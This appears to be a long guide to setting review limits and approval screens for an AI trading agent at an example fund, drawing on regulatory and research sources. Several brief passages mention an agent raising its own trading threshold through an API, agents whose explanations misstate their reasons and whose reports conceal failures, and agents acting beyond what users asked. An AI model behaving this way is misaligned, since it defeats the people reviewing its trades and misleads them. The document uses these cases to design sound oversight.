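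The survey by the Bank of England and the FCA suggested that much of the AI in finance still works at the proposal stage. St. Clair reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (November 26, 2026) that traders don't expect this to change soon, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

Traders have an interest in believing that software can't replace them, so their forecast is weak evidence about the technology. But their point about relationships is plausible for very large orders. When an order equals half a day's trading volume, a trader may do better by calling a shareholder who wants to sell than by letting an algorithm buy for days. So the orders most likely to reach a review threshold may also benefit most from having a person carry them out.

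## Setting the limits that trigger review

To set its review limits, a fund first chooses what to measure about each order. It sets the hard block before the review threshold, because the block caps the damage from an order that the reviewer approves by mistake. It then sets the lower threshold at which a person reviews an order and adds limits on running totals. Finally, it checks that the reviewer can handle the queue, and it adjusts the limits as its records accumulate.

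### Four groups of orders

The example fund's software puts every parent order into one of four groups before anything reaches the broker. These settings are invented, like the fund's other figures.

| Group | Order value | Share of ADV | Source of the news | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent automatically | Up to $2 million | Up to 2% | Company release or regulatory filing | The order goes to market |
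| Sent with an alert | $2–5 million | 2–5% | One established news outlet | The order goes to market and the portfolio manager gets a message |
| Held for approval | $5–25 million | 5–50% | Unconfirmed post, or a story with no clear date | The order waits for the portfolio manager |
| Refused | Over $25 million | Over 50% | No source at all | The software rejects the order |

When the measures give different results, the fund applies the strictest one. A $1 million purchase is small enough to go out automatically, but the fund holds it for review if it is based on an anonymous post.

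An alert is useful only if the order takes a while to execute. If an algorithm takes 20 minutes to buy $4 million of stock, a portfolio manager who reads the alert after two minutes can still cancel most of the purchase. If the order fills in three seconds, the purchase is complete before she reads the alert.

The fund also needs a rule for instruments that have no limits yet. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade body FIA, recommends that systems block any order in an instrument for which nobody has set a maximum order size. Under this rule, an agent that finds a promising story about a commodity future can't trade it until someone at the fund sets that maximum.

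### What each measure misses

Each measure in this table catches a mistake that at least one of the others lets through.

| Measure | A mistake it catches | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notional value | An extra zero in a $1 million order | A $4 million order in a stock that trades $800,000 a day |
| Share of ADV | An order too large for its market | A $20 million bet in a stock that trades $2 billion a day |
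| Share of fund assets | A position too large for the fund | The same bet spread over a dozen related stocks |
| Added portfolio risk | A purchase that repeats a risk the fund already has | A mistaken sale, which usually lowers the measured risk |
| Distance from the market price | A bid of $500 for a $50 share | The wrong company at the right price |
| Novelty and sourcing of the news | A trade on an old story or an unconfirmed post | A decimal error in a trade on real news |

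Most funds will start with a threshold on notional value because it is the easiest to explain and get right. But it can miss even an order with an extra zero. If the agent means to buy $400,000 of stock and orders ten times as much, the $4 million order is still below the $5 million threshold. The threshold catches an extra zero only when the intended order was above $500,000. The fund could catch many of the errors it misses by also holding any order that is ten times the agent's usual size in the same stock.

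A limit set as a share of fund assets works the same as one set in notional value until the fund changes size. Today $5 million is 1% of the fund. If investors withdraw half their money, a $5 million limit becomes 2% of the fund, while a 1% limit automatically falls to $2.5 million.

Added portfolio risk is how much a trade increases the fund's likely daily gain or loss. Suppose the agent buys $3 million of stock in each of six companies, and each stock has a daily volatility of 2%, meaning it typically moves about 2% a day. The daily risk of each position is then $60,000. For n equal positions with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the combined daily risk is the risk of one position multiplied by √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). If the six stocks move independently, the total is about $147,000. If the companies all supply the same customer and their stocks have a correlation of 0.8, it is about $329,000,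 even though the purchases cost $18 million in both cases. Because the correlations come from past prices, the measure can understate the risk when news makes stocks move together that never did before.

To measure how far an order's price is from the market price, the fund needs a current reference price. If good news lifts a stock by 8%, a sensible order is 8% above yesterday's close, and a collar based on that close would hold every such order. An order with no price limit has no price to compare, so the fund has to hold those orders under a separate rule, as Citigroup did from 2018.

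Software should also determine the age and sourcing of the news, because an agent that has mistaken an old story for a new one will describe it as new. News can go stale even before the market opens. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026), three commercial models read the news about S&P 500 companies at 9:15 each morning. Their readings correlated weakly (about 0.075) with the price move from the previous close to the open, and had almost no relation to the move after that. On this evidence, the fund could reasonably classify a story published before the open as old by the time the agent's order executes.

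### The agent's own confidence

An agent can also output a confidence score for each trade, and the fund could hold every order that scores below, say, 70%. This trigger is easy to add, but it works only if the agent's bad trades get lower scores than its good ones.

Researchers usually test whether confidence is calibrated, meaning that forecasts made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The commercial models that Dehkordi and colleagues tested were overconfident, with errors from 0.209 to 0.361. At an error of 0.26, a forecast made with 80% confidence might come true only 54% of the time. A correction fitted on earlier data reduced one model's error from 0.260 to 0.155, which is still large. The researchers' own model had an error of 0.057, but only because its forecasts barely differed from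 the historical averages. If a model gives nearly every trade the same confidence, reviewers can't use that confidence to pick out the bad trades, even when the model is well calibrated.

Better calibration doesn't always change which orders the fund holds for review. Suppose it holds the 5% of orders with the lowest confidence. If a correction lowers every 90% to 70% and every 80% to 60%, the orders keep the same ranking and the fund holds the same ones. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, prove this for any correction that preserves the ranking. A correction can change which orders fall below a fixed cut-off such as 70%, so they also tested fixed cut-offs, fitting them to 2021 news about Nasdaq-100 companies and applying them to 2022 and 2023. None of the 18 set-ups produced a statistically reliable improvement.

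Those set-ups used two small open models that had little skill. They predicted the direction of the next session correctly 50.3–51.8% of the time, while always choosing the more common direction would have been correct 53.8% of the time. Asking a model the same question five times barely helped, because all five answers agreed at least 96% of the time. A larger model might rank its trades better, but a fund would have to show that with its own orders.

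*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) reports much more favourable results. Its classifier, built on LLaMA-3, had a calibration error of only 0.032 on data from June 2024 to January 2026. It was also right 78.7% of the time, which is so far above what other researchers find that the result needs independent replication before a fund relies on it. By contrast, *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) tested whether a language model's news scores could help forecast the next day's market risk. The calibration step gave the scores a weight of zero, so they had no effect. That study covers only one model family and few large market moves.

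Replacing the model can also make an old cut-off meaningless. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, found that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. When Singh and Rezaeimanesh combined one version of their models' confidence scores with a position-size setting fitted to another version, average volatility rose from 8.4% to 11.8%. Similarly, a 70% cut-off that holds 5% of one model's orders for review might hold half of another's.

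The fund can still use low confidence as an extra reason to hold an order. It should never release one on the basis of high confidence, because an agent that relies on a false headline may report high confidence in its trade.

### Estimating market impact

Share of ADV becomes more useful when the fund can translate it into money. The usual tool is the square-root rule:

cost as a fraction of price = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / ADV)

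Y is a number near 1 that researchers estimate from past trades. Suppose Y is 1, the stock's daily volatility is 2% and its ADV is $100 million. A $1 million order is 1% of ADV, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the order costs about 0.20%, or $2,000. A $10 million order costs about 0.63%, or $63,000, which is more than 30 times as much for an order ten times as large.

If the agent expects a 1% gain, the $10 million order would lose almost two-thirds of it to impact. The fund can also solve the formula for the order size that produces a given cost. If it wants to lose no more than 0.25% to impact, the largest order is $100 million × (0.25 / 2)², or about $1.6 million. An order at the fund's review threshold of 5% of ADV would cost about 0.45%. At 50% of ADV, where the fund refuses orders, the estimated cost is 1.4%, more than the whole expected gain.

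The best evidence for the square-root rule comes from Japan. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used records that identified the trading desk behind every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They measured how impact grew with order size in 2,299 datasets on liquid stocks. The average exponent was 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root, and the exponents varied between stocks by little more than chance would produce.

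US evidence is thinner. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) tested the rule on about nine months of trading in Apple shares and found that the square root fitted far better than a straight line. But the public data don't show who placed each order, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged together.

Y is much less certain than the square root. It averaged 0.842 across the Tokyo stocks but 1.501 when Sato and Kanazawa measured it trader by trader. Vasaikar estimated 0.69 for Apple, or 0.34 after correcting for the guesswork. For the $10 million order, these values give costs between about $21,000 and $95,000. A fund that wants its own figure needs about 400 orders to measure its average impact to within 0.1 percentage points, if each order takes a day and the stock ordinarily moves 2% a day.

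The formula also tends to overstate what the fund pays. It describes how far the price has moved by the end of the order, but the fund buys its first shares before most of that move. If the price follows the same square-root curve during the purchase, the average cost is two-thirds of the final move, or about $42,000 for the $10 million order. Using the full $63,000 gives a reasonable margin of safety when setting a limit.

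*Co-impact* (2018) found that the rule worked fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of volume. The $10 million order is at the upper edge of that range, and the rule is unreliable outside it, so the 1.4% cost at half a day's volume is only a rough guess. *Market Impact* (2022) adds that the rule describes whole parent orders, while the impact of a single small order depends heavily on conditions at that moment.

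Speed also matters because, according to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the formula holds when traders execute neither too fast nor too slowly. The futures sale of May 6, 2010 was about 1.3% of the day's volume, so at 2% volatility the formula predicts a move of roughly 0.2%. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Other sellers contributed to that fall, but a fund relying on the formula would have had no warning that rapid selling was dangerous.

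### Choosing the hard block and the review threshold

The fund can set the hard block from its past orders and its limit on single positions. Suppose it has $500 million in assets, may not hold more than 5% of them in one stock, and placed no sound order larger than $19 million in the past year. A block at $25 million would allow orders of that size and stop any single order that would exceed the position limit on its own. If the largest sound order had been $6 million, a $25 million block would be too loose, and the fund could set it at $10 million.

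A single limit won't suit everything the fund trades. FIA suggests different maximum sizes for futures, options and spreads on the same underlying asset. It also recommends checking every changed order against the limit, as Coinbase does.

The fund can base the review threshold on the largest loss it would accept on a trade nobody looked at. If a typical bad trade loses 5%, a $5 million order loses $250,000, or 0.05% of the fund. The portfolio manager may tolerate that once a month but not once a day, so she also needs to know roughly how often the agent is wrong.

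That frequency differs between kinds of order, which is a reason to have more than one threshold. In the earlier example, the expected loss per dollar traded was 500 times as high for a purchase based on a single post as for a routine index-fund purchase. If the fund holds index-fund purchases above $5 million for review, applying the same limit on expected loss would mean holding any purchase above $10,000 that is based on a single post, and at that level it's simpler to hold all of them.

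A new agent has no record to support any of these estimates. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that the ten firms it covered tested new algorithms with small live trades and examined them closely. The example fund could do the same by limiting a new agent to 20 small orders a day for its first month and holding each one for human approval.

### Making the limits add up

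A limit on single orders is easy to get around, even by accident. With a $5 million limit, ten purchases of $1 million in the same stock within an hour all pass, and the fund owns $10 million of stock that no one has reviewed. A cumulative limit of $5 million lets the first five through and holds the sixth for review, because it would bring the total to $6 million.

The fund will also underestimate the cost of the ten purchases if it applies the square-root formula to each one separately. That gives ten times $2,000, or $20,000. But the market responds to the combined buying, which costs about $63,000, the same as one $10 million order. *Co-impact* supports adding the orders up, since it found that the formula applies to the total when several orders push in the same direction at the same time.

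That total includes other investors' orders. If the fund buys $1 million of the stock while others buy $8 million on the same headline, the price moves by about 0.6%, three times what the formula gives for the fund's order alone. The fund can't see those orders in advance, which is another reason to keep a margin of safety.

A cumulative limit must count open orders as well as completed trades. Suppose the fund has bought $3 million of a stock and has an open order for another $2 million. If the agent proposes a $1 million order, the total could reach $6 million. A counter that includes only completed trades would show $4 million and let the order through. FIA therefore recommends checking both current positions and open orders.

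The fund needs a daily total alongside the hourly one, because an agent that buys $1 million every 13 minutes never exceeds $5 million in any hour but can buy about $30 million in a US trading day of six and a half hours. Both totals should count purchases and sales without netting them, because an agent that repeatedly buys and sells $4 million of the same stock keeps paying for market impact while its position barely changes.

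When the limit holds the sixth order, the portfolio manager should see the whole sequence of five completed purchases and five proposed ones, totaling $10 million. If she approves, the software should record permission to buy up to $10 million in total. If it reset the counter to zero instead, the agent could buy another $5 million after the last approved order without further approval.

The same reasoning applies to different stocks bought on one headline. Suppose news of the engineering company's contract leads the agent to buy $3 million of stock in each of six suppliers. With a $5 million limit per headline, the software sends the first order and holds the second, because the two add up to $6 million. It can combine the five remaining orders into one $15 million request, so the portfolio manager has to judge the story only once.

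This requires software that detects when two orders depend on the same story. Grouping them by article isn't enough, because more than half of the articles in the study by Kargarzadeh and colleagues followed up on an earlier story. The agent's stated reasons are also unreliable, since it may describe one purchase as a bet on the contract and the next as a bet on rising defence spending. As a backup, the fund can limit how much it buys in one industry in a day, whatever the reasons.

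The fund has to set its own review limits rather than rely on its brokers' limits. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2019) calls brokers' position limits "speed bumps" because a client may trade through several systems. If the fund sends $5 million in orders through each of two brokers, neither broker sees the $10 million total.

### Checking the reviewer's workload

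Suppose the agent proposes 400 parent orders a day, most of them small adjustments to existing positions. If the fund holds 5% of them for review and each review takes six minutes, the portfolio manager spends two hours a day on 20 orders. If it holds 20%, reviewing the 80 orders takes her eight hours, longer than the US market is open.

She won't spend eight hours. If she has two hours for 80 orders, she can give each one 90 seconds, which may be enough to notice an extra zero but not to read the company's filing. The fund would be holding four times as many orders for review and checking each less carefully. Warnings lost their value in a similar way at Citigroup, where traders saw so many that they routinely overrode them.

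The fund can base the limits on how much time the reviewer has. If she can spare two hours a day, the limits may send her 20 orders. To test the proposed limits, the fund applies them to last quarter's orders and counts how many she would have had to review each day. It should count each order only once, even if the order needs review for more than one reason. If 12 orders a day exceed the value limit, six exceed the ADV limit and five have weak sources, but three orders fall into two of those groups, she has 20 to review.

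Even if held orders average 20 a day, some days can be much worse. If a major headline produces 12 held orders within ten minutes, the reviewer needs 72 minutes to review them all at six minutes each, and the last trades may no longer be worth making. Combining related orders into one request helps most at these times.

If the queue is still too long, the fund can send doubtful news stories to an analyst, train a second reviewer or make the agent trade less. It can also raise the threshold if it accepts a larger loss from a mistake that nobody reviews. Asking the same person to work faster is the worst choice. The FCA saw similar pressure at some firms, where a few staff had to investigate large numbers of alerts about possible market abuse.

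### Who may change a limit

ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set pre-trade controls together, with support from IT. Traders know how much trading a stock can absorb, risk staff know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know what the law and the clients permit. If a firm lets its traders set their own soft blocks, ESMA expects the firm to train them to do so. FIA recommends that staff independent of trading manage position limits wherever possible.

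A fund can make its review threshold easier to lower than to raise. The portfolio manager may lower it immediately, since that only creates more work for her. To raise it, she needs the risk manager's agreement and a written reason. Any temporary increase should have an end date, after which the software restores the old figure. Citigroup loosened a price limit in March 2020, and the looser limit stayed in place for more than two years because nobody reviewed it.

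FIA considers it useful for firms to manage limits through an API, which lets one program control another. But an agent with access to the same API could raise its own threshold to complete a trade. The fund should keep access to the API separate from the agent's trading credentials.

Each limit also needs a named owner. The FCA's review found that some firms had not clearly defined or recorded who was responsible for the controls. At such a firm, an outdated limit can stay in place because everyone assumes someone else is responsible for it.

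### What to record and when to recalibrate

ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use those counts when they revise the control. A fund that holds orders for approval needs more detail. For each held order, it should record the measure that triggered the review, the order's value on that measure, the limit in force at the time and the market data behind the calculation. It should also record the model version, the news sources, the reviewer's decision and how long the review took.

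Suppose the fund holds 1,200 orders for review over 60 trading days. The value limit triggers 700 of these reviews, and the portfolio manager finds three mistakes. Weak sources trigger 200, and she finds 20. She finds a mistake in 10% of the weakly sourced orders and in fewer than one in 200 of the large ones, so it might be better for her to review more weakly sourced orders and fewer large ones. The fund could raise the value limit slightly and also hold orders based on stories that only one news outlet has reported.

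The firm should be careful about raising the threshold far, because the few mistakes among large orders are the most expensive. A low count may mean that the reviewer is missing mistakes, which only deliberately planted errors can reveal. The count may also be low by chance. If the reviewer finds no mistakes in 300 orders, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

To estimate the mistakes that the limits let through, the fund has to review a random sample of the orders it sent automatically, perhaps 20 a week, because the records of held orders don't include those mistakes. The FCA found that some firms similarly re-examined a random sample of market-abuse alerts that their staff had already closed.

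A quarterly review is sensible, but some events call for an earlier one. ESMA expects firms to test their controls again after an incident that suggests a control isn't working, or after a major change in the market. A new model, a new kind of security or a large change in the fund's size should also prompt a review.

Under the square-root formula, market impact rises in proportion to volatility. If the stock's daily volatility rises from 2% to 4%, the impact of a $5 million order doubles from about 0.45% to 0.89%. To keep the impact at 0.45%, the fund would have to cut the threshold by three quarters, to $1.25 million. That would fill the review queue on the busiest days of the year, so the fund may prefer to reduce the size of the agent's orders until volatility falls. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure their market impact during the day and update their limits accordingly,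 where feasible. A fund could let software tighten the limits automatically but require a person to loosen them.

Triggers based on news go out of date too. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of Cathie Wood, a well-known fund manager. Before 2022, news about her trades appeared to coincide with gains in growth stocks, but in 2022 and 2023 the link weakened or reversed. A fund that let its agent act on such stories without approval would have needed to notice the change in its own results.

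Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* argues that firms should treat their limits as risk models, test them against real trading data and have someone formally approve the results. The advice is sound, though Deloitte sells help with this work. Before the example fund raises its threshold from $5 million to $7 million, it can run last year's orders through both versions, then add a zero to each order and run them again. With the $5 million threshold, the software stops every altered order that was originally above $500,000. Raising the threshold lets through those that were originally between $500,000 and $700,000, and the risk manager can count them before she agrees to the change.

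## What a portfolio manager can check before approving

The $10 million order for the engineering company's shares is waiting on the portfolio manager's screen. She can't repeat the agent's research in six minutes, but she can check the facts most likely to make the trade a mistake. Software checks some of these faster and more reliably than she can, which leaves her time for the ones that need judgement.

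### Six minutes with the $10 million order

| Check | What software can establish | What she has to judge | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the source real and current? | Where and when the story first appeared; whether a filing or company release carries it | Whether two reports are one report repeated | 60 |
| Does the story concern this company? | Whether the name, ticker and listing match | Whether the news matters to shareholders | 45 |
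| Has the price already moved? | The change since the first report | Whether the rest of the gain is worth the cost | 30 |
| Do direction and size fit the mandate? | Banned securities, position limits, the agent's usual size | Cases the mandate doesn't clearly cover | 45 |
| What exposure results? | New totals by stock, industry and risk | Whether the fund has already made the same bet | 60 |
| How will the order be executed? | Duration, share of volume, estimated cost | Whether the speed suits the news | 60 |
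| What would show the trade to be wrong? | Whether a chosen warning sign has appeared | Which sign to choose | 60 |

The portfolio manager can check the source first, because the other checks are pointless if the story is false. Suppose the software traces a headline about a government contract to a news agency and finds no filing or company release. A trade magazine also has the story, but it quotes the agency, so the fund still has only one source. The portfolio manager can look for the government's notice of the contract. If she can't find one, the story is unconfirmed and she has good reason to reject the trade.

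Software can match the company's name to its ticker, but judging whether the contract is large enough to matter takes some thought. If the company is worth $10 billion, the 1% rise the agent forecasts would add $100 million to its value. A $2 billion contract with a 10% profit margin would earn $200 million before tax over its life, so the forecast is plausible if investors didn't expect the company to win. A $300 million contract with the same margin would earn only $30 million, too little to justify the forecast.

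The portfolio manager can quickly check the price to see how much of the expected gain is left. The stock was at $50.00 when the headline appeared and is now at $50.10, so a fifth of the gain is gone. At $50.60, none of it would be left.

The software can confirm that a 2% position is within the fund's limits and normal for this agent, but it can't determine whether a company that repairs naval ships counts as a defence company under the client's mandate. If nobody has settled that question, the portfolio manager should refuse the order and ask compliance staff, because six minutes is too short to interpret a client contract.

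Checking exposure also requires some knowledge of the business. If the fund already owns two of the company's suppliers, the purchase increases the fund's exposure to a single government budget, even if the software classifies the three companies under different industries.

The execution plan can overturn a decision that looked easy. At 10% of the market's volume, the order takes about 20 minutes in a stock that trades $2 billion a day but the whole day in one that trades $100 million. When a signal has a half-life h and the fund buys steadily for a time T, the average share of the gain still available is:

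h × (1 − 2^(−T/h)) / (T × ln 2)

With a half-life of 30 minutes, the 20-minute purchase would capture 80% of the remaining gain and the all-day purchase 11%. For the slower stock, the remaining gain of 0.8%, or $80,000, would shrink to about $9,000, while the estimated market impact is $42,000. The order could pass the first five checks and still be a bad trade at this size.

Finally, the portfolio manager writes down what would change her mind. She might decide to sell if the company hasn't confirmed the contract by noon, or if a losing bidder challenges the award. These warning signs are harder to explain away if she chooses them before the fund owns the shares.

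### What the screen should show

Approval screens often describe an instruction without its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents that work with people's computer files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. In another 80, users had let the agent act without asking. The trading equivalent of a bare command is "BUY 200,000" followed by a ticker. A better screen would show this information, in this order:

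1. The order as the software will send it: direction, company, shares, dollars, share of the fund, share of ADV and price limit.
2. The limit that triggered the review.
3. The earliest report of the news, with its time, a link to the original, the number of independent sources and the price since then.
4. The fund's position, industry exposure and cash after the trade.
5. The execution plan, with its speed, likely finish and estimated cost.
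6. The agent's explanation, which stays closed until she opens it.

Software should calculate the first five figures from the order and the fund's records, without using the agent's description. If it can't calculate a figure, the approve button should stay off so nobody can click past the problem, as the trader did at Citigroup.

The explanation comes last because of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research in which people agreed with an AI system more often when they saw its answer before forming their own.

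More information can also make a reviewer's judgment worse. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes an FCA experiment that asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five invented credit decisions and challenge any that were wrong. Each person received one of four kinds of explanation. Those who saw more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident but judged worse on average. A list of all the data available to the algorithm helped people notice faulty logic but made it harder to notice that the algorithm had used incorrect data. The participants were consumers judging loans, and professionals may cope better with more information. Still, the findings are a reason to have software flag doubtful inputs so that the portfolio manager doesn't have to find them in a long list.

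The screen should offer more than "approve" and "reject". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. If the portfolio manager rejects this order because she doubts the story, the agent might next propose buying the company's largest supplier. She needs one button to stop every trade based on the story and another to approve a smaller order.

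A screen might also show the agent's trading record, which should include only live trades made after the model's training ended. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a student group at the University of Texas whose language-model strategy predicted Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly. The strategy failed when the students tested it on dates just after the training data stopped.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

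A language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by producing likely text, so nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the order. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what drove their actions and wrote reports that concealed failures. They also cite evidence that people take a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

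The fund can test an explanation by changing the agent's input. If the agent writes that it is buying because of the contract, software can run the agent ten more times with the same data but without the headline about it. If the agent still proposes a 2% purchase in nine of those runs, the contract was probably not the reason. The test needs several runs because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

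An explanation is more useful as a list of claims to check. The agent might call the contract unexpected while citing an article from last week that named the company as the favourite. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (Arizona State University, 2026) is an interview with Tian Lu, who found in a field experiment on lending that contradictions like this helped people correct an algorithm. Loan officers who could see the factors behind a recommendation didn't overrule it much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule, mainly ones where the factors conflicted. Officers who disagreed too often made worse decisions. Lu gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

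### How often reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention from seeing too many warnings. Too many approval requests can have the same effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users of its coding agent who gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The largest recent test also comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous ones. To test this, the company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated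 check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

People refused only six commands that the software had allowed, so adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have raised the total refused from 937 to 943. This is a strong argument for giving software every check it can do, although a portfolio manager has more at stake than a paid tester in an artificial workspace, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

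The timing of the misses is more worrying for a fund. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more ordinary requests. Fatigue might not explain the whole drop, because those who got through 50 requests may already have been the fastest clickers. Even so, a portfolio manager is in a similar position. If she reviews 20 orders a day and one in 200 contains a serious mistake, she approves good orders for about ten days between bad ones.

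Reviewers can miss unauthorized actions even when the queue is short and such actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people who decided on every action let through about 40% of those seven.

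Another group in the same experiment first wrote standing rules, and let through about 60%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. A fund that writes "refer to the portfolio manager" into every rule would have the same problem. It needs to decide in advance which trades it will never accept.

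Approval records are also a poor basis for giving the agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a portfolio manager approves 300 orders in a row, the agent may be performing very well, or she may have stopped reading the orders.

Most of this evidence comes from outside finance, and much of it from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research in general for the same disconnect from how people do the work.

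### One click, a typed amount, a reason or a colleague

The extra times in this table are rough guesses.

| Design | What it adds | What can still get through | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | A record of who approved | Anything she didn't look at | None |
| Entering the size | A figure to compare with the order | The right amount of the wrong stock | 10 seconds |
| Stating a reason | A record of her own thinking | A reason borrowed from the agent | 30–60 seconds |
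| Second approver | Another chance to notice a mistake | A mistake that the screen hides from both | 6 minutes |

One-click approval is reasonable for an order that software has checked thoroughly and that the fund could afford to get wrong, but it is too easy for the $10 million order.

A portfolio manager can check an order's size by entering how many dollars she means to invest and letting software compare her answer with the order. This is better than having her retype "200,000" from the screen, which tests only whether she can copy a number. The comparison is most useful when she picks the amount before she sees the agent's, so the screen could show her the news, hide the proposal and ask whether she would buy or sell, and how much. If she answers "buy, $3 million" and the agent has proposed $10 million, she should take a minute to look into the difference.

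Researchers call such deliberate obstacles cognitive forcing. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes them as a way to make people engage more critically with AI output, but warns that many such measures depend on users knowing their own limits. They may not work as well on a trading desk, where people repeat the same step 20 times a day and soon learn to do it without thinking.

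A written reason can also help show that a manager had a "reasonable and adequate basis" for a trade, which the CFA Institute requires of its members even when a machine proposes the trade. Unlike "Agree with agent", a note such as "Contract confirmed in the government's notice; worth about 2% of the company's value; not yet in the price" is some evidence of such a basis. Software could reject a reason that closely matches the agent's text, but a tired reviewer would soon learn to reword the agent's text.

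A second approver helps more when the two people miss different mistakes. If each catches 60% of mistakes and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. If both overlook the same mistakes, they still catch only 60%. The second person should decide without seeing the first one's answer, and should preferably start from the original news. A second approval doubles the work, so the fund might require it only for trades above $15 million.

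A fund can also change what it asks people to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding products that request one decision on a whole plan, and others that let users attach comments or changes to an approval. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people read plans, which is another reason to combine related orders into one request. It doesn't show that they catch more errors, because they may just have more opinions about plans.

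### Experiments with financial algorithms

Giving a professional the final say doesn't necessarily improve a machine's financial advice. In a study with one of Germany's largest savings banks, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), bankers could change an AI system's advice on investing in personal loans before it went to customers. The bankers changed the type of advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same.

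Customers nevertheless followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had taken part, especially for riskier investments. A follow-up experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable but did not make them think the advice was better. Clients may take similar comfort from a portfolio manager's signature, whether or not she has caught any errors.

*Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest experiment on trading. Students at two Australian universities traded a security whose true value they knew, in a type of market that often produces price bubbles. In 13 sessions they could use simple trading robots alongside their own orders, and in four they could trade only by hand. Some groups could stop and replace their robots at any time, while others couldn't stop a robot once it was running.

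Contrary to the researchers' expectations, robots didn't reliably bring prices closer to the true value. The average gap was 179 cents with manual trading, 172 when people could stop their robots and 209 when they couldn't. These differences could be due to chance, so the power to intervene didn't reliably improve prices either.

Participants who combined robots with manual trading earned more, though they may just have been better traders. Crashes were less likely in trades that involved a manual order, but some small manual orders made sudden price surges more likely. The paper opens with quantitative trader E.P. Chan's warning that overriding a model by hand is seldom a good idea, and these results neither confirm nor refute it. Nobody in the experiment approved individual robot orders, so the results are better evidence about supervising an algorithm than about reviewing a trade before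 release.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that, on most of the evidence, neither the power to override a government algorithm nor an explanation of it improves outcomes. The bankers' results fit that conclusion. The loan officers did better, but only when they had a specific sign that something was wrong. The fund's software could give the portfolio manager similar signs, such as a warning that a story is older than the agent claims.

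### Is human review an illusion?

*Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that human oversight of AI-driven markets is fragile and often illusory. People can't absorb information or react quickly enough to supervise systems that trade at machine speed, yet regulators and firms rely on them to keep those systems accountable. The paper cites Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash as examples. It proposes automatic circuit breakers that adapt to the market, constraints that firms impose on models before approving them, and agents that monitor themselves and refer only ambiguous cases to people.

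Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider human checks on individual AI outputs inadequate and want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. A case at the hedge fund Two Sigma supports their view. According to the CFA Institute, a researcher there changed live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years, and the firm settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025. A reviewer who saw the resulting orders one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the changes.

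Defenders of human review can reply that the examples involve a different kind of decision. At Knight, people were trying to stop software that was already trading, while the portfolio manager reviews about 20 orders a day before they reach the market. Neither example shows a second person missing a fault after spending several minutes on a large order beforehand. Anthropic promotes automated review but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At Bridgewater, a portfolio manager must sign off on every trade the system suggests, according to Sury, who doesn't report how many trades the managers refuse.

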